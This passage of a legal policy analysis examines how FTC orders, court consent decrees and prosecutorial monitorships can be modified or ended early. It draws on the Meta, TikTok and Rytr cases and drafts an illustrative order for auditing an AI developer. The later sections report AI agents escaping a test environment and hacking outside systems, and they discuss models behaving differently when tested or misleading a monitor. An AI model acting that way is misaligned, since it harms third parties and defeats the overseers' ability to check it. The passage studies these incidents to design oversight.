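In Gallo and colleagues' study, most of the improvement at monitored companies disappeared after the monitor left, so ending oversight early is likely to matter. How easy that is depends mainly on whether the terms are in a judge's order, an agency's order or an agreement with prosecutors.

### What a judge requires

Swift and Armour, the meatpackers that had failed to get their 1920 decree thrown out, later asked to change it because the grocery trade had become more competitive. The Supreme Court refused in 1932. Justice Cardozo wrote that they would have to show a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions, a standard hardly any company could meet.

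The Court relaxed this test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with a separate cell for each person awaiting trial. The number of prisoners then grew faster than the officials had expected, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some of the cells. The Court held that anyone who wants to change a consent decree must show two things:

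- the facts or the law have changed significantly since the parties agreed to it;
- the proposed change is "suitably tailored" to the new circumstances.

A change in the facts can justify changing a decree if it makes the decree much more burdensome, unworkable or harmful to the public. But a party normally can't rely on something it already expected when it signed. Suppose an AI developer that plans to release a new model every month agrees to let outsiders test each one before release. It could not easily get out of this later by complaining about how often it releases models. It would have a better argument if Congress passed a law requiring a different kind of test.

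*Rufo* concerned a public institution, but courts have since applied its test to many decrees with companies. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a case about Arizona's schools, the Supreme Court added that a judge should end a decree once a "durable remedy" has fixed the original violation.

### The FTC's power to reopen its own orders

The FTC does not need a judge to change an order it issued itself. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission do so if changed facts or law require it, or "if the public interest shall so require". The second ground is very broad because the commissioners decide what the public interest requires.

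*Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the FTC changes an order. The FTC sends the company an order to show cause, which lists the proposed changes and the reasons for them. If the company doesn't respond, the FTC treats its silence as consent. If the two sides disagree about important facts, the commissioners or an administrative law judge hear evidence. The commissioners who proposed the changes then decide whether they are justified. The company can appeal to a federal appeals court, which has to accept the FTC's factual findings if the evidence supports them.

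### Meta's fight over the 2019 Facebook order

In May 2023, after the assessor found gaps in Meta's privacy program, the FTC used this procedure to propose much stricter terms. Meta went to court to stop the FTC. Judge Timothy Kelly had approved the settlement in 2020, and Meta argued that only he could change it.

The stipulated order Kelly signed was five pages long. Nearly all the detailed duties were in Attachment A, which the FTC issued as its own order a few days later. In November 2023 Kelly ruled that Attachment A was not part of his order, so he had no power over what the FTC did with it.

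Two days later Meta filed another lawsuit, this time arguing that the FTC's proceeding violated several parts of the Constitution. Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the proceeding in March 2024, because Supreme Court precedents were against Meta on every point. The appeals court also declined to halt it.

The FTC held its own hearing on Meta's objections that November. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republicans on the commission, asked Meta's lawyer what the agency should do if it thought Meta had broken the order. The lawyer said it could seek contempt or civil penalties, which only a court can impose (FTC transcript, 2024). Ferguson seemed sympathetic. According to Insurance Journal (2024), he said that responding to a violation by rewriting the order seemed "foreign" to him.

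He nevertheless voted for the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, which the agency issued on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump took office. It rejected these arguments:

- Meta said Section 5(b) covers only orders that follow a hearing, and a consent order has none. The FTC answered that the law covers any order issued under Section 5, and that a company that settles simply gives up its hearing.
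- An FTC rule requires consent agreements to mention that the agency can modify the order, and Meta pointed out that the 2020 documents did not. The FTC answered that the power comes from the statute, so it exists whether or not anyone mentions it.
- Meta said the FTC was really trying to enforce the order, which is a job for the courts. The FTC answered that it was only setting rules for the future and could not punish anyone for the past.
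- Meta said a settlement is a contract, and one side can't rewrite a contract alone. The FTC pointed to the agreement Facebook signed in 2011, which accepted that the agency could alter the resulting order in the same way as any other.

Meta also found it hard to believe that a company would pay $5 billion for a settlement that the other side could reopen. The FTC replied that the money settled past violations and did not protect Meta from new terms. That is legally correct, but a company negotiating a settlement today would be sensible to offer less if it expects the terms to change in three years.

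Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with his colleagues that the FTC had the power to modify the order over Meta's objection. He disagreed only with the majority's suggestion that improving an order could count as a kind of enforcement. He thought it never could, because new terms do not make a company obey the old ones. The commissioners did not decide whether the facts justified modifying the order.

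### The appeal over Attachment A

On 16 May 2025, the D.C. Circuit overturned Judge Kelly's ruling. Judge Randolph wrote in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025) that Attachment A was part of the court's order after all.

The documents were ambiguous. The stipulated order's title included the words "injunctive relief", and the only such relief was in Attachment A. But Attachment A carried the FTC's heading, docket number and signature. The appeals court therefore looked at what Kelly had written when he approved the settlement in 2020. He had praised the stipulated order for spelling out Facebook's obligations precisely, and nearly all of those obligations were in the attachment. He had also warned Facebook about what he might do if it violated the attachment's terms, which would have made little sense if he had no power over them.

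Randolph relied on *Kokkonen*, the 1994 case in which a judge lost control of a settlement because the dismissal order did not mention its terms. Here the order included them, so Kelly kept jurisdiction. But the appeals court did not decide whether the FTC could change its own copy of the order, and sent that question back to Kelly.

Meta then renewed its request, arguing that the FTC "may not modify a final judgment entered by an Article III court" (an ordinary federal court), according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. The Trump administration could have dropped the matter, since the proposal came from Lina Khan's FTC, but it kept defending the agency's power. The government replied that Meta had negotiated its settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*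 (April 2026).

The latest public step seems to be a hearing in November 2026, where Meta's lawyer told the judge that only his court has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). There was no sign of a ruling by early December, and it is still undecided whether Meta must accept the stricter terms the FTC proposed more than three and a half years ago.

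### Why the location of the terms matters

The dispute looks technical, but the same clause can be much easier or harder to change depending on who issued it:

| | FTC order | Court decree | Agreement with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on changes? | The commissioners | The judge | Prosecutors and the company |
| What is the test? | Changed facts or law, or the public interest | The *Rufo* test | Whatever the agreement allows |
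| Can the government end oversight early on its own? | Yes | No | Usually |
| Can it impose stricter terms if the company objects? | The FTC says yes, subject to appeal | Only if the judge agrees | Usually only after a breach |

An FTC order is the most flexible kind, which would be useful for AI. If a new kind of model made an old containment test useless, the FTC could propose a better test without waiting for a new violation. But the agency could drop the test altogether in the same way.

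Meta wanted its terms in the court's order to protect itself from a hostile FTC. But if the terms are part of that order, even an FTC that wanted to release Meta could find it harder to do so, because setting aside the agency's own copy of the terms wouldn't remove them from the court's order. Meta could also face contempt, as well as civil penalties, for breaking them.

If the government is right that there are two separate orders, the arrangement may serve the public well, because the FTC could add duties to its own order while the court's order continued to set a minimum. An AI settlement could deliberately create two orders, but it should say so plainly. The five-page order and its attachment have already led to two years of argument about which document contained what.

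### The TikTok decree

A judge can keep an order in force even if the government and the company both want it to end. In 2019, Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million and accepted a court order to settle claims that it had illegally collected information about children under 13. Some of its duties to keep records and report corporate changes last until 2029. The government can also demand further reports under penalty of perjury and contact employees directly (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*).

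In August 2026, TikTok and its former parent company, ByteDance, settled a newer children's privacy case with the Justice Department. They agreed to pay $300 million at once and another $100 million if a court ended the 2019 order. Constantin (2026) points out in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* that the additional $100 million is about 17 times the original penalty. TikTok may have valued its release at that amount, or the government may have negotiated the extra money for trying to arrange it. Either way, the government had a financial reason to argue that the oversight was no longer necessary.

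According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the government argued that circumstances had changed. TikTok's American business had new owners, with ByteDance holding less than 20%, and had built better systems for checking users' ages. The government also argued that nobody in 2019 had expected Congress to force a sale, and that the children's privacy law would still apply to TikTok without the order.

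These are real changes, and no one opposed the request. But Judge George Wu, in Los Angeles, wrote in a tentative ruling on 18 September that he needed more details to tell whether the changes amounted to "a durable remedy" and whether ending the order was "suitably tailored" to them (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

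News reports differ on how much the judge refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole $400 million settlement. In the other accounts, he refused to end the 2019 order, a refusal that put only the last $100 million at risk. His tentative ruling would also let the government try again with better evidence, so the decree may still end before 2029 if a judge is given good reason to end it.

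Before Wu, a federal judge in Chicago had reacted the same way. In June 2025, the judge refused a joint request by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Townstone, a mortgage company, to undo a settlement the bureau had reached under President Biden. The judge was concerned that people would lose confidence in final judgments if a new administration could simply undo them.

### How the FTC set aside the Rytr order

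Rytr, the AI writing service, was subject only to an FTC order. Its software could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The order became final that December and prohibited Rytr from selling a service dedicated to writing reviews. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner voted against it.

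A year later, the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside. It said the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. It also cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or end any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC concluded that Rytr's order imposed such a burden.

There is a respectable case for the decision. People can use a review-writing tool honestly, for instance to turn rough notes about a restaurant into readable sentences. The complaint relied mainly on what dishonest users might do with the tool, not on proof that particular fake reviews had hurt anyone. If offering the tool was not illegal, Rytr should not have had to remain under the order for 20 years just because it was too small to fight the government. Ferguson had made this argument from the start, so he did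 not invent it to suit the Action Plan.

The case against the decision is that very little had changed except the commissioners. Rytr had agreed to the order and given up its right to challenge it. The order banned only one type of service, so the burden on innovation was probably small. And if a new majority can cancel an order because it disagrees with the old majority's legal theory, a company has a good reason to sign whatever the FTC wants and wait for the next election.

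The second reason is more worrying for AI oversight than the first. A defective complaint affects only one case, and careful lawyers can avoid it. But almost any order that requires outside testing will slow a developer down a little, so a future FTC could nearly always call it a burden on innovation. The Action Plan also covered consent decrees, but the FTC would have to persuade a judge to change or end one, and a change in White House policy is unlikely to satisfy *Rufo* by itself.

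### Justice Department monitorships that ended early

Prosecutors can usually end a monitorship with even less formality. In May 2025, on the day he issued the narrower policy on monitors, Galeotti told prosecutors to review all existing corporate agreements and consider ending some early. They were to weigh how long the agreement had lasted, whether the company's risks, owners or managers had changed, how much its compliance program had improved, and whether it had reported its own misconduct.

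These conditions are sensible, because a monitor with nothing left to find wastes money and the chance of early release gives a company a reason to improve quickly. But a company can meet most of them on paper, and prosecutors do not have to publish their assessment.

Glencore is the clearest public example of monitorships ending early. The company pleaded guilty in 2022 to foreign bribery and to manipulating fuel prices, and accepted a monitor for each case. The US Justice Department ended both monitorships in early 2025, more than a year ahead of schedule. The department does not seem to have published a detailed explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether Glencore had finished the required work or the department had lost interest in monitors.

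There also seems to be no complete public list of early terminations for 2025 or 2026. Some companies disclose them to investors, but others may never mention them.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and control of the FTC

Congress originally tried to protect the FTC from sudden changes in policy. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a president can't appoint all of them in one four-year term. The law allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

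In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging cause for removal. Slaughter, who had dissented from the Facebook settlement in 2019, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will. Meta had made a similar argument against the commissioners' protection from removal in its constitutional lawsuit, but Judge Moss rejected it in 2024 because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding.

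The president can now fire a commissioner the same day they refuse to drop an order. The ruling also lets a president who wants tougher oversight of AI insist on it. The administration's approach has already shifted once under the same president. In December 2025 the FTC was removing a burden on an AI company, and by the following autumn it was demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The FTC still has to follow Section 5(b), but the section protects companies better than it protects the public. A company can appeal stricter terms, but when the FTC loosens an order, the company has no reason to appeal and nobody else has an obvious right to. The two Democratic commissioners could at least have published a dissent explaining what was wrong with the Rytr decision, but they were no longer on the commission by then.

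For AI companies, the connection to the White House is especially close, because Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force. He might have to decide whether to enforce an FTC order against a company while the task force needs that company's cooperation. There is no evidence that he has relaxed enforcement in exchange for cooperation, but a 20-year order will span several chairmen and presidents, and some of them may be more willing to do so.

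### Designs that can survive a change of policy

The contrast between TikTok and Rytr suggests that a court-entered decree is the best single protection against an order being ended early. The government wanted to end both companies' orders. A judge asked for evidence in TikTok's case, while the FTC needed only its own commissioners' votes to end Rytr's. These are only two cases, and judges do sometimes approve early endings, but the difference follows directly from the rules.

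A judge can keep a decree in force and still be unable to make the government enforce it. If the Justice Department stopped reading a monitor's reports, for example, the company might have little to fear. State attorneys general can help if they are parties to the case, because they can enforce the terms themselves.

For example, when most terms of Microsoft's antitrust judgment were about to expire, several states asked for an extension, and the judge granted it over the Justice Department's opposition. In May 2025, the Justice Department abandoned a proposed federal decree over Minneapolis's police, and a judge dismissed the case. But the city had made a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, supervised by a state court, and that agreement and its monitor stayed in place.

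States can take on large technology companies. In August 2026, Meta settled child safety claims with 47 state attorneys general for up to about $17 billion and promised to change some of its products (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). A federal judge in California questioned the lawyers about the details and then approved the part of the deal involving 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. States that joined a case against an AI developer would need their own legal claims, probably under their consumer protection laws. Congress could also weaken their position by overriding state rules on AI. A company could then argue that the law had changed significantly, which is a ground for changing a decree under *Rufo*.

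A fixed term does much less than the other two. Rytr's order was set to last 20 years but ended after one, and Glencore's monitors also had fixed terms. Whether a term lasts depends on the rules for shortening it. A fixed term can still be valuable in a court decree, because the company has to justify leaving early and cannot get out merely by waiting for a new president. Google's search judgment lasts six years, which is longer than any one presidential term.

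Careful drafting can also make a decree harder to escape. *Rufo* normally rules out relief for changes that a company expected, so the decree could list the changes the parties expect, such as new owners, larger models and more frequent releases. It could include a procedure for updating the technical tests, so that the company can't use an outdated test to justify ending the whole order. It could also require anyone who asks to end the decree early to file the monitor's most recent findings with the court, which is roughly the kind of evidence that Judge Wu did not get.

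## What an order over an AI developer could and could not secure

Outside researchers have reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, but on terms that OpenAI set. In August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how OpenAI's agents worked together. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list further restrictions. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

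A court order could take those decisions away from the company. But whoever drafts the order has to know what access a reviewer needs and describe it precisely enough for a judge to enforce.

### What access a competent review needs

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information" so they can verify a developer's claims about its safety and security and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. This involves more than testing a model, because a model might behave well in every test even if the company's test environments were easy to escape from.

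How deep the access must go depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs. They varied how much of the model's inner workings each probe could see, how many of the model's answers it could study, and how large the probe was. The results differed a lot:

- To measure whether a simple model treated two groups differently, the probes mainly needed more answers and more computing power. Seeing inside the model helped little, because unfairness of this kind shows up in the answers.
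- To catch a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, the probes had to see more than the answers. With only the final answers, they did no better than guessing, however many they had.
- To detect lies by language models, seeing inside helped most. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

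The first two experiments used tiny purpose-built models, and the largest language model in the third had 72 billion weights, so the exact numbers may not apply to the most advanced systems. Access to the models' internals also didn't produce a general lie detector. The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

Still, the second result matters for an order against a company accused of misleading people. A developer might offer to let a monitor ask the model unlimited questions if its inner workings stay private. That could be a fair trade in an audit for discrimination, but the monitor couldn't tell whether the answers were genuine.

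Some developers have offered more than this voluntarily. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said in September that they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, responded with a list of conditions (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)). The companies are free to reject those conditions, but a judge could enforce them if they were part of a decree.

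### Why vague terms fail

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires injunctions to be specific, also applies to injunctions in consent decrees. The judge must describe the company's duties in the order itself, rather than by referring to another document.

A judge should not simply order a developer to comply with the White House accord or with its own safety policy, which the company could rewrite. The White House also has a voluntary AI security framework, but in early September more than two dozen organizations were still asking it to publish the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). If an order referred to an unpublished framework, the public could not tell what the company had to do.

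The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, vacated the FTC's order against LabMD because it was too vague. A LabMD employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about roughly 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information (Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*). The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair to consumers, but objected that the order "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished" (Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018)).

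Rule 65(d) did not directly apply to this agency order, but the court demanded similar clarity because LabMD could have faced fines of up to $41,484 a day, or contempt, for violating it. Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority* explains that imposing such penalties under an unclear order would have denied the company due process.

The judges also considered how a court would enforce the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program includes a certain precaution, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The judge would have to choose between them, and would then be rewriting the order at a hearing meant to decide whether LabMD had violated it. After several such hearings, the judge would be managing the company's data security. The FTC could have avoided this problem by ordering LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

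A developer under an order to maintain "robust internal controls" could likewise bring its own expert to court after every escape. A judge would hesitate to punish the developer for violating that requirement, even though it had agreed to it.

Specific terms have a drawback too, because AI changes quickly and an exact list of required safety tests could be out of date within months. An order would probably work best if it specified exactly what access the monitor gets and left judgments about safety to the monitor, because a judge can decide whether a company delivered its logs on time without knowing anything about AI safety.

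### An illustrative order

Suppose the FTC and two state attorneys general sue a developer that advertised independent audits it never commissioned, and whose AI agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. The developer settles, and a federal judge signs an order with the following terms, which turn the accord's promise of an external auditor into duties a court can enforce. The numbers are only examples. Separate terms would let the government choose the monitor and require the company to pay into a fund the company does not control.

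> *Clause 1: Systems covered.* This order covers every AI model that the Company trains with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and every model derived from one. It covers them from the start of training, whether or not the Company releases them. It also covers the computers and software that the Company uses to test them.

PwC left some of Facebook's independently run businesses out of its privacy assessment, and this clause is meant to prevent a similar gap. A list of named models would be simpler but would soon be useless. The clause includes unreleased models because the escapes that led to the accord happened in testing. The threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk. The clause also covers derived models, so that the company can't avoid oversight by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

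> *Clause 2. Records.* Within five business days of a request, the Company must give the monitor complete copies of (a) the results of any safety evaluation, finished or not; (b) the logs of any test in which a model contacted a computer outside the test environment; and (c) a list of all computing use, by date, project and team. The Company must create these records automatically, prevent employees from editing them, and keep them for five years. The monitor may interview any employee without a manager present.

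HSBC could not give its monitor some data because the bank did not have it, so the developer has to create records as well as share them. Raw logs matter because a company may not know about an incident it ought to report. Fortune reports, for example, that OpenAI did not realize its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

The list of computing use lets the monitor check whether the other records are complete. If thousands of chips were used for a week on a project that isn't on any list of evaluations, the monitor knows to ask about that project.

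> *Clause 3: Access to models.* The Company must let the monitor run any tests it chooses on any covered model, with the model's safeguards on and off, and see the model's internal calculations. The Company must supply as much computing power for the monitor's work as it used for its own safety tests of that model. Company staff may observe the tests for security reasons, but the Company may not use the tests to train a model.

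This clause would have let METR's researchers query the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The computing allowance matters because a right to run tests is of little use if the monitor has only enough computing power for a few. The ban on training stops the company from using the monitor's tests to teach a model the answers.

> *Clause 4: Security.* The monitor must work on computers that the Company provides and may not copy a model's weights. Nobody on the monitor's staff may work for another AI developer during the appointment or for one year afterwards. The Company may object to a particular person on security grounds, but must keep giving the rest of the team access.

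Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone from working inside two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). These worries are reasonable, because a leak of model weights could itself be a safety disaster. The clause addresses them in advance so that the company can't later cite security to delay everything. Its main drawback is that some of the few qualified people will refuse the job if it keeps them out of the industry for a year.

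> *Clause 5: Deadlines.* The Company must give the monitor access within 14 days of this order. It must notify the monitor 20 business days before releasing a covered model or first giving it internet access. The monitor must report on the model within those 20 days. The Company must report any escape within 24 hours of discovering it. The monitor must assess the Company's containment of its models every six months.

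The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. FTC privacy orders do, but their deadlines are much too long for AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model for British testing, which suggests that new models can be only weeks apart. If a developer released one every month, a two-year assessment period would cover 24 models. If the assessor then had 60 days to finish, as Facebook's does, the report could arrive 26 months after the first model's release.

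The clause does not let the monitor block a release, which the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta could have allowed, because a veto would discourage honest reports. If the monitor's report is alarming, the government can ask the judge for an emergency order.

> *Clause 6: No misleading the monitor.* The Company must not give the monitor false information, conceal a record the monitor has requested, change a test because the monitor will see it, or punish an employee for talking to the monitor. If the Company has evidence that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the Company must give the monitor that evidence within five business days.

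Carnival secretly prepared its ships for inspections, and managers at HSBC softened an internal audit before the monitor saw it. At an AI developer, a model could also mislead the monitor, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The company's own researchers would probably notice first.

> *Clause 7: Reports.* The monitor must send every report to the FTC, the states, the court and the Company at the same time. The monitor must state in each report what it could not check. The monitor must publish its conclusions within 30 days. The Company may ask the monitor to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but may not change the findings.

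Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private talks. A person familiar with earlier reviews said that companies' secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. When the two overlap, the monitor should at least publish its conclusion.

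Reports go to several recipients because any one of them could ignore or suppress bad news. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is supposed to be independent, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

> *Clause 8: Disputes.* If the Company objects to a request, it must still give the monitor the material on time, and the monitor must keep the material sealed until there is a ruling. A special master appointed by the court will rule within ten days, and the ruling applies unless the judge changes it. The monitor may go directly to the judge. For each day a record is late, the Company will pay 0.01% of its previous year's revenue.

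The United Auto Workers' monitor lost most of a year to an argument over documents. The parties cannot bind the judge to a timetable, so the clause relies on a special master, usually an experienced lawyer or retired judge whom the court appoints to handle part of a case. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $1 million a day for a late record, compared with the FTC's usual maximum of $53,088. Environmental consent decrees also often set daily penalties in advance.

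A developer would strongly resist several of these terms, particularly the access to unreleased models and the automatic penalties. The complaint would have to allege the escapes as well as the false advertising, or the company could argue that most of the testing was unrelated to the case.

### One company, one accusation, one country

Even if the developer accepted every clause, the order would bind only that developer and people who act for it or knowingly help it break the terms. Its competitors could still test their agents however they liked, so the developer would press for weaker terms, arguing that strict ones would put it at a disadvantage.

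The order also depends on an alleged violation. If a developer makes no promises and has had no known incidents, the government would have no case against it, even though it may be building a more dangerous model than the developer under the order.

An American judge can make an American company produce records it keeps abroad, but has little power over a developer in Beijing or Paris that does no business in the United States. Other governments would have no right to the monitor's confidential reports. Britain's recent experience shows that voluntary access can be fragile. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. By the end of the month, according to Kelly, OpenAI was also expected to keep new models from the institute.

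Even an American agency that wanted to share the reports would face legal obstacles:

- Export rules can require a license before anyone shows controlled technical information to a foreign national, even inside the United States. A finding that a company's logs are incomplete should cause no difficulty, but a description of a new hacking technique might.
- The government can classify results that it produces or controls. Information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret by law even if a private company produced it, so a test of whether a model can help build one may have results that few people are allowed to read.
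- Federal employees can commit a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

A 2006 law lets the FTC share confidential material with foreign law enforcement agencies, but only if they are conducting their own investigations of similar conduct and promise to protect the material. The FTC can still refuse to share it when those conditions are met.

### What an international agreement would need

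Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI that surpasses humans at everything. The institute considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out what it might take for governments in the coalition to know whether the others were obeying. Its inspectors would check compliance with an agreement between governments, which is a very different job from the monitor's.

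| | Illustrative order | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | One company | Every country that joins |
| What does the overseer check? | How the company tests and contains its models | Whether anyone is training a model above a set size or doing banned research |
| What access does the overseer get? | The company's records, staff and models | Continuing physical access to AI chips, and interviews with researchers |
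| What other evidence is there? | Employees who come forward | Whistleblowers, power use, chip sales and national intelligence |
| What happens after a breach? | Fines and contempt | Sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project |

The agreement would ban new training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The illustrative order applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so the agreement would ban training any new model that the order's monitor would examine.

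Showing that nobody was training a large model in secret would be harder. The coalition would have to find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Even perfect records of one company's computing would not reveal a secret project elsewhere.

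Another difference is that Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to distrust each other, so their plan supports each country's own efforts to check compliance. China would have little reason to rely on a monitor chosen by American officials and supervised by an American judge.

This proposal is unusually demanding, and by its own account the political will for it does not exist yet. A more modest treaty, perhaps one that only required countries to report escapes, could use evidence much like the monitor's. American orders could also help inspectors learn practical skills, such as keeping computing records that a company can't alter, or testing a model without learning how to copy it.

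### An international body as monitor or recipient

No one seems to have published a proposal to name an international body in an American decree, so this is an analysis of how existing rules might apply.

Making an international body the monitor would be legally awkward. Nothing obvious prevents the parties to a decree from choosing a foreign organization, but the organization would have to consent, and the judge would need some control over it. American law gives many international organizations immunity from lawsuits, so if one of them leaked a model's secrets, the judge might only be able to remove it as monitor. No international body yet seems to have the staff and authority to inspect AI developers.

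It would be easier to send the monitor's reports to a foreign regulator. The company could consent to sharing its own information, the order could require the government to seek any export license needed, and the monitor could leave out classified results. HSBC's monitor reported to a British regulator, although that regulator had its own order.

The term would still have to fit the lawsuit, and it would fit best if the company had harmed people abroad. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents hacked two Australian government agencies as well as Hugging Face. If a complaint included intrusions like those, the order could reasonably require that Australia receive the findings on containment.

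But the American government would have to agree to all this, and it would get nothing in return. A decree would give foreigners access to one American company without giving Americans access to any foreign one. Under a treaty, the United States could gain access to Chinese developers in exchange for access to its own.

### Should the government seek orders before Congress acts?

The best reason to seek an order now is that Congress has not passed a law making oversight of AI developers enforceable. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would require audits of the most advanced developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. California has a law on advanced AI, but Goyal and colleagues point out that its definition of a serious incident is so narrow that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging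 Face attack.

The FTC, by contrast, already has its powers and an open investigation, so if it has a good case, it could get a monitor inside a company without waiting for new legislation. The monitor's public reports would also give Congress evidence it currently lacks about what an outsider can find out at an AI developer and what that costs.

The strongest objection to an order is that it could make people feel safer than they are. A monitor with a narrow assignment could miss a serious problem at an AI developer, as PwC did at Facebook, and the developer would advertise the favorable report. The order could prohibit the developer from presenting the monitor's work as approval of its models, but people might still assume that other developers were under similar supervision.

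Critics could also argue that an order would delay legislation. Lina Khan told ABC News that Congress needs to legislate, as it did for railroads, drugs and nuclear power. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A well-publicized settlement with one company could make that seem less urgent. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when Facebook settled for the second time in 2019, seven years after its first order. That is consistent with the objection but does not prove it, because privacy bills also failed over disputes about state law and private lawsuits.

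An order might also change who lobbies for an oversight law. The company under the order would have a reason to support one, because its competitors would then have to pay for the same oversight. Those competitors would have a reason to oppose the law, and they would outnumber the company.
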